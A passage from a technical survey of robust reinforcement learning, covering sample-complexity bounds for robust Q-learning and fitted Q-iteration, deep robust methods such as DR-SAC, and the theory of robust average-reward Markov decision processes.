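To reach accuracy $\varepsilon$, the algorithm needs a floor $\ell$ proportional to $\varepsilon$. The gradients in step 2 can be as large as $1/\ell^2$, so the error after $N$ transitions is of order $1/(\ell^2\sqrt N)$, and $N$ must grow like $\varepsilon^{-6}$. The regression in step 3 has targets of size up to $1/\ell$ and needs about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ transitions. The number of blocks grows only logarithmically, so if the function families are accurate enough, the total is of order $\varepsilon^{-6}$, up to logarithmic factors. Reducing the error by a factor of ten therefore requires a million times as much data, compared with a hundred times as much for the tabular methods with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ bounds.

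This gap comes from the shrinking floor, which matters only where the best $u$ is close to zero, for instance at pairs whose next state is certain. If the best $u$ always stayed above a known positive number, a fixed floor would add no bias, and the same calculation would give $\varepsilon^{-2}$. Linear features do not cause the gap, because the bound stays at $\varepsilon^{-6}$ even with one feature per state-action pair, when the algorithm is tabular and all approximation errors can vanish. The single trajectory does not cause it either, since Jiao and Li reach $\varepsilon^{-2}$ from a single trajectory for total variation. No lower bound shows that $\varepsilon^{-6}$ is necessary.

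The greedy policy again loses at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the error in $Q$, which is 200 times the error when $\gamma=0.99$. The amount of data required by the bound grows with the sixth power of the inverse error, so guaranteeing a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ takes $200^6$, or $6.4\times10^{13}$, times as much data as guaranteeing an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in $Q$.

In practice the tabular version needs far less. Mandal and colleagues test it with $\gamma=0.9$ on a small grid with a cliff, where moves slip with probability 0.1. The error relative to the exact robust solution falls over six million transitions, and floors of 0.1 and 0.3 end closer to that solution than a floor of 1. The learned policy stays farther from the cliff, but it does worse than the ordinary policy when the slip rate is near its training value.

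*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* recovers the $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rate with a different uncertainty set, in which the adversary chooses in each state how to mix $K$ given transition models (for example, inventory simulators with low, normal and peak demand). Once the learner's and the adversary's policies are fixed, the process is an ordinary Markov process, so standard evaluation methods work with linear features. The algorithm needs about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples to evaluate or optimise a policy, up to the approximation error, with no restriction on $\gamma$ or on the size of the set. But it needs samples from all $K$ models, whereas the other methods sample only the nominal one.

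### Learning rates when the dynamics are known

The difficulty also shrinks if the learner knows how the system responds to noise, as in the continuous-state paper by Wang and colleagues, where the next state is $f(x,a,w)$ for a known $f$ and random noise $w$. For an adversary that sees the current action, the robust Bellman equation is

$$V(x)=\sup_a\Big\{r(x,a)+\gamma\inf_{\psi\in\mathcal P}\int V(f(x,a,w))\,\psi(dw)\Big\}.$$

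For an adversary that does not see it, the equation becomes

$$V(x)=\sup_\phi\inf_{\psi\in\mathcal P}\iint\big[r(x,a)+\gamma V(f(x,a,w))\big]\,\phi(da)\,\psi(dw).$$

The learner observes $n$ noise values and solves the equation with their empirical distribution at the centre of the uncertainty set. Each noise value can be inserted into $f$ at every state and action, so it provides information about all of them. In a general decision process, a transition observed at one state-action pair may give no information about another.

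The rates depend on the set. A Wasserstein set limits the average cost of moving the noise from its nominal values to new ones, so the adversary can use values that never occur in the data. The worst error over all states then falls like $n^{-1/2}$. The second family of sets limits the average under the nominal distribution of

$$\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)},\qquad k>1,$$

where $t$ is the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of an outcome. For $k=2$ this is half the χ² divergence, and as $k$ approaches 1 it approaches KL. The error falls like $n^{-1/\max\{k',2\}}$, where $k'=k/(k-1)$. Accuracy $\varepsilon$ thus takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples for $k\ge2$, $\varepsilon^{-3}$ for $k=1.5$ and $\varepsilon^{-11}$ for $k=1.1$.

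Rare events explain the slow rates. An adversary with a fixed budget can raise the probability of a rare outcome from $p$ to order $p^{1/k'}$. An outcome with $p=1/n$ is missing from a sample of size $n$ more than a third of the time, yet it can change the worst-case value by about $n^{-1/k'}$. The tabular KL bounds keep $\varepsilon^{-2}$ only because they include $p_{\min}$, and no such lower bound on the probabilities applies here.

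Wang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates, apart from a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$ for the divergence sets. The rates are the same for both kinds of adversary, and the dimension of the state affects only the constants. The proofs assume a bounded state space and a value function that changes smoothly with the state. For the adversary that does not see the action, they also assume finitely many actions. The rates describe only the statistical error. Solving either equation over a continuum of states remains a separate computational problem.

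### Fitted Q-iteration

With unknown dynamics and recorded data, one can fit the adversary's multiplier as a function as well. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, do this for total variation in an algorithm called robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI). They assume an absorbing failure state, so the lowest value is always 0. Each round has two fits:

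1. Find the function $g(s,a)$ that minimises the average of $\max\{g(s,a)-V(s'),0\}-(1-\sigma)g(s,a)$ over the dataset.
2. Fit the new $Q(s,a)$ by least squares to the targets $r+\gamma\big[(1-\sigma)g(s,a)-\max\{g(s,a)-V(s'),0\}\big]$.

For next values 10, 6 and 1 and $\sigma=0.1$, the best $g$ is 10, and the bracket has average $9-3=6$. This is the worst-case expected next value when the adversary can also reach a state of value 0.

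The final policy's loss falls like $1/\sqrt N$ in the size of the dataset, so accuracy $\varepsilon$ requires about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ transitions. The total variation dual has no square root and needs no floor. The theorem again requires a small closure error, and its bound goes to infinity as $\sigma$ goes to zero. It also requires the dataset to cover the states that any policy would visit under the nominal model, but the failure state makes coverage under the adversary's models unnecessary.

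Later papers vary this scheme. *Model-Free Robust $\phi$-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* (2024) replaces the limit on the adversary with a penalty and adds newly collected data to the recorded data. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) lets the learner collect its own data and bounds the fitted operator's error under the distribution of whichever policy the learner runs. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) evaluates a fixed policy, using as its target a weighted average of the mean next value and the mean over the worst outcomes, which requires no search over multipliers.

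### Deep methods and the source of their gains

Deep methods replace linear features with neural networks, and no convergence theorem covers them. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) modifies soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a Q-network and a policy network together and rewards the policy for acting randomly. It replaces SAC's target with the worst case over a KL set and fits the multiplier with another network. The KL formula needs several next states for each state-action pair, but the recorded data contain only one, so a generative network supplies the rest.

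Mandal and colleagues also try a neural version of their method on a pendulum whose motor reverses the commanded torque with probability 0.1 during training. The table gives results from both papers.

| Environment | Change after training | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with torque reversals | Reversal probability 0.25 | Double DQN, an ordinary deep Q-learner | Return higher by 129 and 125 for two robust versions |
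| LunarLander | Engine power changed by 20% | SAC and other offline methods, including RFQI | 240, against less than 180 for every other method |
| HalfCheetah | Joint damping changed by up to 50% | SAC | Above 6,300, against a fall to below 5,950 |

The first row comes from the best-controlled comparison. In each of ten runs, the robust and ordinary learners start from the same trained network and make the same number of Q-updates, with different targets. The 95% intervals for the two gains are 95 to 164 and 86 to 165. The robust target is therefore the most likely source of the gain. But the adversary here simply raises the probability of a reversal to 0.25 wherever a reversal does harm. An ordinary learner trained with a reversal probability of 0.25 would face nearly the same problem, and the comparison does not include one.

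The KL results are harder to attribute to the robust equation. HalfCheetah's simulator is deterministic, so the nominal model gives each state-action pair a single next state. A KL set around that model contains only the model itself, so the exact robust target would equal SAC's. Changing the damping coefficient leads to different next states, which lie outside the set at any radius. The generative network does produce varied next states, so in effect the method penalises values that change sharply near the predicted next state, which is a form of smoothing. Running SAC with the same generated states and a radius of zero would separate the effect of the generated states from that of the robust target, but Cui and colleagues' main ablations vary the generative model and the inner solver instead.

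The same reasoning applies to Panaganti and colleagues' tests on CartPole and Hopper, which are also deterministic. When the next state $s'$ is certain, the total variation adversary moves probability $\sigma$ to the failure state, and the worst-case value is $(1-\sigma)V(s')$. As with contamination sets, the robust equation is then the ordinary one with discount factor $\gamma(1-\sigma)$. RFQI's reward fell more slowly than that of ordinary fitted Q-iteration as the stiffness of Hopper's leg joint changed, but a shorter planning horizon might have had the same effect. On CartPole, RFQI did about as well as a method that trains on several perturbed models.

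RFQI's weak results in the later comparison may have little to do with robustness, since it did poorly on Pendulum and HalfCheetah even without perturbations. Cui and colleagues suspect that its underlying learner, which stays close to the recorded actions, did not suit their datasets. RFQI also took 238 minutes to train on LunarLander, compared with 36 for their method and 16 for SAC.

SAC may be a partly robust baseline. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), its bonus for randomness is equivalent to robustness against changes in the reward. The survey also describes the main alternative for continuous control, which trains a second network as the adversary. This approach needs no explicit uncertainty set but gives no formal guarantee.

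For small uncertainty sets, solving the robust equation and adding a penalty are almost the same thing. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, use the expansion

$$\inf_{\mathrm{KL}\le\sigma}\mathbb E[V(s')]=\mathbb E_{P^0}[V(s')]-\sqrt{2\sigma\,\mathrm{Var}_{P^0}(V(s'))}+O(\sigma).$$

For next values 10, 6 and 1 and $\sigma=0.1$, the first two terms give 5.45, close to the exact 5.4. The tabular algorithm drops the adversary and keeps running estimates of the mean and the mean square of the next value, which need only one sample per update. Its error falls like $n^{-1/2}$. The proof that the approximate operator contracts requires $\gamma(1+\sqrt{2\sigma})<1$, which limits $\sigma$ to about 0.00005 when $\gamma=0.99$. The method also worked at larger values of $\sigma$ in the experiment.

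With linear features, the penalty can apply to the parameters of the value function, as in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025), where the robust operator includes a regularisation term. For neural networks, the paper adds a similar penalty on every parameter except the bias of the last layer, by analogy with the linear case and without deriving it from an uncertainty set.

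## Long-run average reward

At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives 500 steps from now counts for less than 1% of the same reward today. For a factory or a call centre that runs for years, it often makes more sense to maximise the average reward per step, in which early and late rewards count equally. The robust version of this objective is

$$\sup_{\pi}\ \inf_{\kappa}\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \frac1n\,\mathbb E^{\pi,\kappa}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

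The limit inferior is the lowest level to which the average keeps returning. An ordinary limit may not exist, because a player with memory can make the average fluctuate forever.

### An equation with a constant gain

Suppose that the best worst-case average is the same number $g$ from every starting state. For $\gamma$ close to 1, the discounted value of state $s$ is then roughly $g/(1-\gamma)+h(s)$, where $h(s)$ is the advantage or disadvantage of starting in $s$. Inserting this into the robust Bellman equation and letting $\gamma$ tend to 1 gives

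$$g+h(s)=\sup_{\phi}\ \inf_{p_s\in\mathcal P_s}\ \sum_a\phi(a)\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p_{s,a}(s')\,h(s')\Big].$$

The number $g$ is the gain, and $h(s)$ is the relative value of $s$. For SA-rectangular sets, the equation for action-values is

$$g+Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\inf_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\max_bQ(s',b).$$

The proof of a unique solution in the discounted case does not work here. Adding 5 to every entry of $h$ adds 5 to both sides, so the equation can determine $h$ only up to a constant. The operator on the right keeps $h$ and $h+5$ the same distance apart, so it is not a contraction in the maximum norm, and Banach's fixed-point theorem does not apply.

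The equation may have no solution. If the system can never leave either of two states, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0, the equation requires $g=1$ in the first and $g=0$ in the second. Even when a solution exists, value iteration may not find it. If a system alternates between a state with reward 1 and a state with reward 0, the gain is ½ and the relative values differ by ½. But starting from zero, repeated updates give (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and so on, so the difference keeps switching between 1 and 0.

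The average can also jump when a transition probability changes slightly. Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a state with no reward from which the system moves, with probability $q$ per step, to a state where it stays forever and receives a reward of 1 at every step. The average reward is 1 for every positive $q$ and 0 for $q=0$. With $q=0.001$, a learner that draws 1,000 samples may well miss the transition and then estimate an average of 0 instead of 1. The discounted value at $\gamma=0.99$ is about 9 out of a maximum of 100, so the same mistake causes a much smaller error relative to the maximum.

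### When a solution exists

In *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, Wang and Si (2025) prove that the equation has a solution exactly when the gap between the highest and lowest discounted values stays bounded as $\gamma$ tends to 1. They also give conditions on either player that guarantee a solution for S-rectangular sets.

The condition on the controller's side is that, under every stationary policy, the adversary can steer the system between any two states in some group, and the system eventually leaves all other states for good. Suppose the adversary can bring the system from the best state to the worst in 50 steps on average. The controller earns at most 50 before reaching the worst state and then gets only that state's value, so the gap between the two states' values is at most 50 for every $\gamma$. The theorem also assumes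 that both players' sets of choices include their limit points.

The condition on the adversary's side requires that the controller be able to steer the system in this way under every transition table in the set. This guarantees that the equation with the supremum and infimum swapped has a solution. The solution also solves the original equation if the set is SA-rectangular and the controller may choose single actions, or if both players' sets of choices are convex.

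The robust average-reward equation always has a solution if the uncertainty set is a total variation set with the same positive radius $\sigma$ for every state and action, and the adversary may move probability to any state. The discounted values of any two states then differ by at most $1/\sigma$. But the resulting average-reward guarantee is informative only if the system can recover from what the adversary may do to it. The machine that never breaks in the nominal model had a worst-case discounted value of about 50 at $\sigma=0.01$, but its worst-case average reward is 0 for every positive $\sigma$, because the adversary eventually breaks it and it stays broken.

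Earlier work made the stronger unichain assumption, under which each combination of a policy and a table produces a single group of states that the system visits forever. Wang and Si show how restrictive this is with a queueing example. One server divides its time between two queues, each with room for two customers. If it always serves the shorter queue, it can get stuck with the first queue empty and the second full, or the other way round, so this policy has two such groups. The controller can still reach either state from the other by choosing which queue to serve. The adversary-side condition therefore holds if all tables in the set allow the same transitions.

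When the gain does depend on the starting state, Wang and Atia replace the single equation with two, for SA-rectangular sets:

$$g(s)=\max_a\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')g(s'),\qquad g(s)+h(s)=\max_{a}\min_{p}\Big\{r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s')h(s')\Big\}.$$

In the second equation, the players may use only the actions and rows that are optimal in the first. The first equation takes priority because any difference in long-run average reward eventually outweighs any finite early reward. Every finite solution gives the correct average from each state, but a finite solution may not exist. Even without one, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal if the uncertainty set includes its limit points, and the policy's average reward is the limit of $(1-\gamma)V^*$ as $\gamma$ tends to 1.

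This does not extend to all S-rectangular sets. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille showed in 2023 that an optimal policy may not exist under average reward, and that when one exists, it may have to depend on the history.

### For which players the gain is correct

If the constant-gain equation has a solution, Wang and Si prove that $g$ is the max-min average reward from every starting state when

- both players are history-dependent,
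- the controller is stationary and the adversary is history-dependent, or
- both players are static.

The proof adds up the equation along a trajectory. Let the controller use a $\phi$ that attains the supremum in each state. Whatever the adversary does, the expected reward at step $t$ is at least $g+\mathbb E[h(s_t)]-\mathbb E[h(s_{t+1})]$. Over $n$ steps, the relative values cancel except at the two ends:

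$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\ \ge\ ng+h(s_0)-\mathbb E[h(s_n)].$$

The last two terms stay bounded, so they vanish after division by $n$. The same calculation shows that a stationary policy loses at most $\eta$ per step if it comes within $\eta$ of the supremum in every state. With discounting, these per-step losses add up to at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, which is the discounted bound on the total loss.

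The opposite inequality requires the adversary to respond to the controller's action probabilities at every step. If these probabilities depend on the history, the response may have to as well. A static adversary cannot respond this way, so the theorem excludes the case of a history-dependent controller against a static adversary.

The three-state example with rewards of 1 and −1 illustrates that case. The repeated coin toss is again the best stationary policy, and the value equation has the solution $g=0$, with relative values 0, 1 and −1 for $I$, $G$ and $B$. A controller with memory can learn from its first transition which action leads to $G$ and keep taking it. The system then alternates between $I$ and $G$, which gives an average reward of 0.5.

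| Equation | Gain | Players for whom the gain is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Action-value equation | −0.5 | Controller that never randomises, history-dependent adversary |
| Value equation | 0 | Controller that may randomise, history-dependent adversary |
| Value equation with supremum and infimum swapped | 0.5 | History-dependent controller, static adversary |

With discounting at $\gamma=0.9$, the policy that learns from its first transition guaranteed about 3.84, compared with 4.74 for a controller that knows the adversary's table in advance. Under average reward this difference disappears, because a finite number of mistakes does not affect the average. Wang and Si prove more generally that if the controller can steer the system under every table, a history-dependent controller gets the same worst-case average as one that knows the static adversary's table. As in the discounted case, convexity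 makes memory unnecessary. When convexity allows the supremum and infimum to be swapped, all the pairings have the same value.

### Learning from samples

For total variation sets, Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, show how many samples a learner with a generative model needs under the unichain assumption. Let $H_0$ be the difference between the highest and lowest relative values in the nominal problem, and $H_\sigma$ the same difference in the robust one. Up to logarithmic factors, the requirement is

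$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\min\{H_0,H_\sigma\}+\sigma H_\sigma^2\Big)$$

if $\varepsilon$ is below about $\sigma H_0$. If $\varepsilon$ is larger, the second term drops out. The adversary can lower the best average by at most $\sigma H_0$, so a learner that accepts a larger error can solve the nominal problem and ignore the adversary. The method that attains this rate plans in an estimated discounted problem with a suitable $\gamma$, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can do substantially better.

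If every state-action pair has the same radius, $H_\sigma$ is at most $1/\sigma$, and the sample requirement is at most of order $SA/(\sigma\varepsilon^2)$. The discounted bound of Shi and colleagues gives the same order for $\sigma$ above $1-\gamma$ when error is measured per step. Yang and colleagues also allow the radius to differ between pairs, and robust learning can then require many more samples. For example, with $H_0=10$, $H_\sigma=100$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about a hundred times the ordinary requirement of $SAH_0/\varepsilon^2$.

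Model-free learning needs a replacement for the discounted contraction. Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, find a contraction in a semi-norm, a measure of size that ignores constants added to every entry. They assume that under every deterministic policy, the nominal model can reach every state from every other and does not cycle with a fixed period. They also assume that for some number of steps $L$, whatever sequence of policies the controller uses, the distributions of the state after $L$ steps from different starting states have a common part of weight at least $\epsilon_L$. Two copies of the system that start in different states can then be coupled so that they are in the same state after $L$ steps with probability at least $\epsilon_L$, so the effect of the starting state fades.

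Their Q-learning algorithm updates every state-action pair in each round, using one sample for contamination sets and the capped multilevel method for total variation and Wasserstein sets. It then subtracts one fixed pair's entry from every entry in the table. Without this step, the entries would drift upwards by roughly $g$ times the step size per round. The error in $Q$ is at most $\varepsilon$ after about $SA/\varepsilon^2$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the contraction. A greedy policy then loses at most $2\varepsilon$ per step.

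For total variation, the proof also requires the radius to be below both $\epsilon_L/(2L)$ and $b_0/(2m)$. Here $m$ is a number of steps after which the system can be in any state under every deterministic policy, and $b_0$ is the smallest $m$-step transition probability under any of these policies. Since $b_0$ is at most $1/S$, the radius must be below 0.0005 for a system with 1,000 states. Neither the existence of a solution nor the model-based bound requires such a small radius, so the restriction probably comes from the method of proof.

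For contamination sets, the only restriction needed is $R<1$, and the overlap assumption is unnecessary. As in the discounted case, the adversary only adds a constant and shortens the horizon. Choosing the free constant in $Q$ so that $R\min_s\max_bQ(s,b)=g$ leaves the ordinary Bellman equation with discount factor $1-R$. Discounted Q-learning therefore solves the problem, and the robust average reward is $R$ times the lowest discounted state value.

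The actor-critic method of Xu and colleagues alternates between estimating the robust action-values of the current policy and shifting its action probabilities towards better actions. Earlier analyses of such policy updates assumed that the learner had exact robust action-values. The method needs about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ policy updates and, in total, on the order of $SA/\varepsilon^2$ samples for contamination sets and $(SA)^2/\varepsilon^2$ for total variation and Wasserstein sets. It again requires small radii for the last two sets, and its assumption about the nominal model also covers randomised policies.

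### Learning policies for sets that are not rectangular

A joint confidence region for all transition probabilities is usually not rectangular, and for non-rectangular sets there is in general no one-step equation. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, show that under average reward a controller facing a static adversary does not need such an equation.

Their argument uses regret. If $g_P$ is the best average reward under table $P$, the regret after $T$ steps is $Tg_P$ minus the reward collected so far. Suppose a learning algorithm's expected regret grows more slowly than $T$ under every table in the set. Its average reward then tends to $g_P$ under each table, so the algorithm is robust-optimal, with a guarantee of $\inf_Pg_P$. It needs neither the uncertainty set nor a solution to the inner problem, although finding $\inf_Pg_P$ may still be hard.

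Such an algorithm does not always exist. Suppose the first action leads permanently to a state with reward 1 or a state with reward 0, and the adversary chooses which action leads to which state. The controller visits the starting state only once, so it cannot learn from a mistake. Every policy therefore has an expected average reward of at most ½ under at least one of the two tables, while a controller that knows the table gets 1. Such an algorithm does exist if, under every table, the controller can steer the system as in the queueing example. Algorithms for ordinary average-reward problems then have regret of order $\sqrt T$ with high probability, and Wang and Si turn this into a bound on expected regret by restarting the algorithm after periods that double in length.

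An optimal long-run average guarantees little about early rewards. With one state and two actions, worth 1 and 0, a policy that takes the worse action at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has an average of 1. But after a million steps it has lost 1,000 in total reward, and the loss grows without limit. A learning algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$ can have the same problem, because it never stops exploring.

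To limit this loss, Wang and Si construct a policy that starts by following a stationary policy optimal against the worst table $P^*$, while a statistical test checks whether the observed transitions are consistent with $P^*$. If the test rejects $P^*$, the controller switches to a learning algorithm until the current period ends. Period $j$ has $2^j$ steps and a false-alarm probability of at most $2^{-\zeta j}$, with $\zeta>1$, so the total expected loss from false alarms is finite. If the true table differs from $P^*$, the test usually detects this quickly, and the learning algorithm then earns more than the guaranteed average.

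Let $D$ be the difference between the highest and lowest relative values of the stationary policy under $P^*$. In the long run, the policy's expected total reward falls short of $T\inf_Pg_P$ by at most

$$\frac{2^\zeta}{2^\zeta-1}\,D+\frac1{2^{\zeta-1}-1},$$

which is about $1.14D+0.33$ for $\zeta=3$. The theorem assumes that $P^*$ is unique, which is not true in the three-state example, where both tables are equally bad. It also assumes either that the stationary policy keeps visiting every state under $P^*$ or that its observed transitions can reveal every other table. The bound applies to each table as $T$ grows, so under a table only slightly better than $P^*$ the shortfall may be larger for a while. The controller also has to find $P^*$ first, which the plain learning algorithm does not require.
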